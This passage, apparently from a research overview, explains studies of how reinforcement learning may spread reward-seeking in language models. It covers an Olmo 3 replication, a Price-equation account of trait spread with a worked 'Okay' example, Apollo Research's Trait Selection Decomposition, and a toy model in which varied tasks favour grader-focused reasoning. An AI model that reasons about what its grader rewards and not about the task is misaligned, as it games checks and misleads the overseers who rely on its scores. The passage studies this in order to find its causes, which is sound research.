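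In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a small replication on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that the result may depend on the model or the training.

### Why some traits spread

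Other work asks how training makes traits like reward-seeking more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, in a toy model with a small number of possible outputs. If s measures how strongly an output shows a trait and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

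where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of replies begin with "Okay" and an update makes them 1.5 times as likely on average. Their share rises to 30%, and the covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1. The equation holds whether "Okay" itself raises the reward or merely appears in replies that score well for other reasons.

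Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training setups and models. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can change the cause instead of only penalizing the behaviour.

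The variety of training tasks may be one pressure toward reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking with habits that score well without such reasoning. A habit may work in only a few kinds of task, while reward-seeking can help in many. In the toy model, greater variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. If real training works the same way, giving each task its own format rules and penalties could strengthen this pressure, because a model that looks for the grader's rules would have an advantage in every task.
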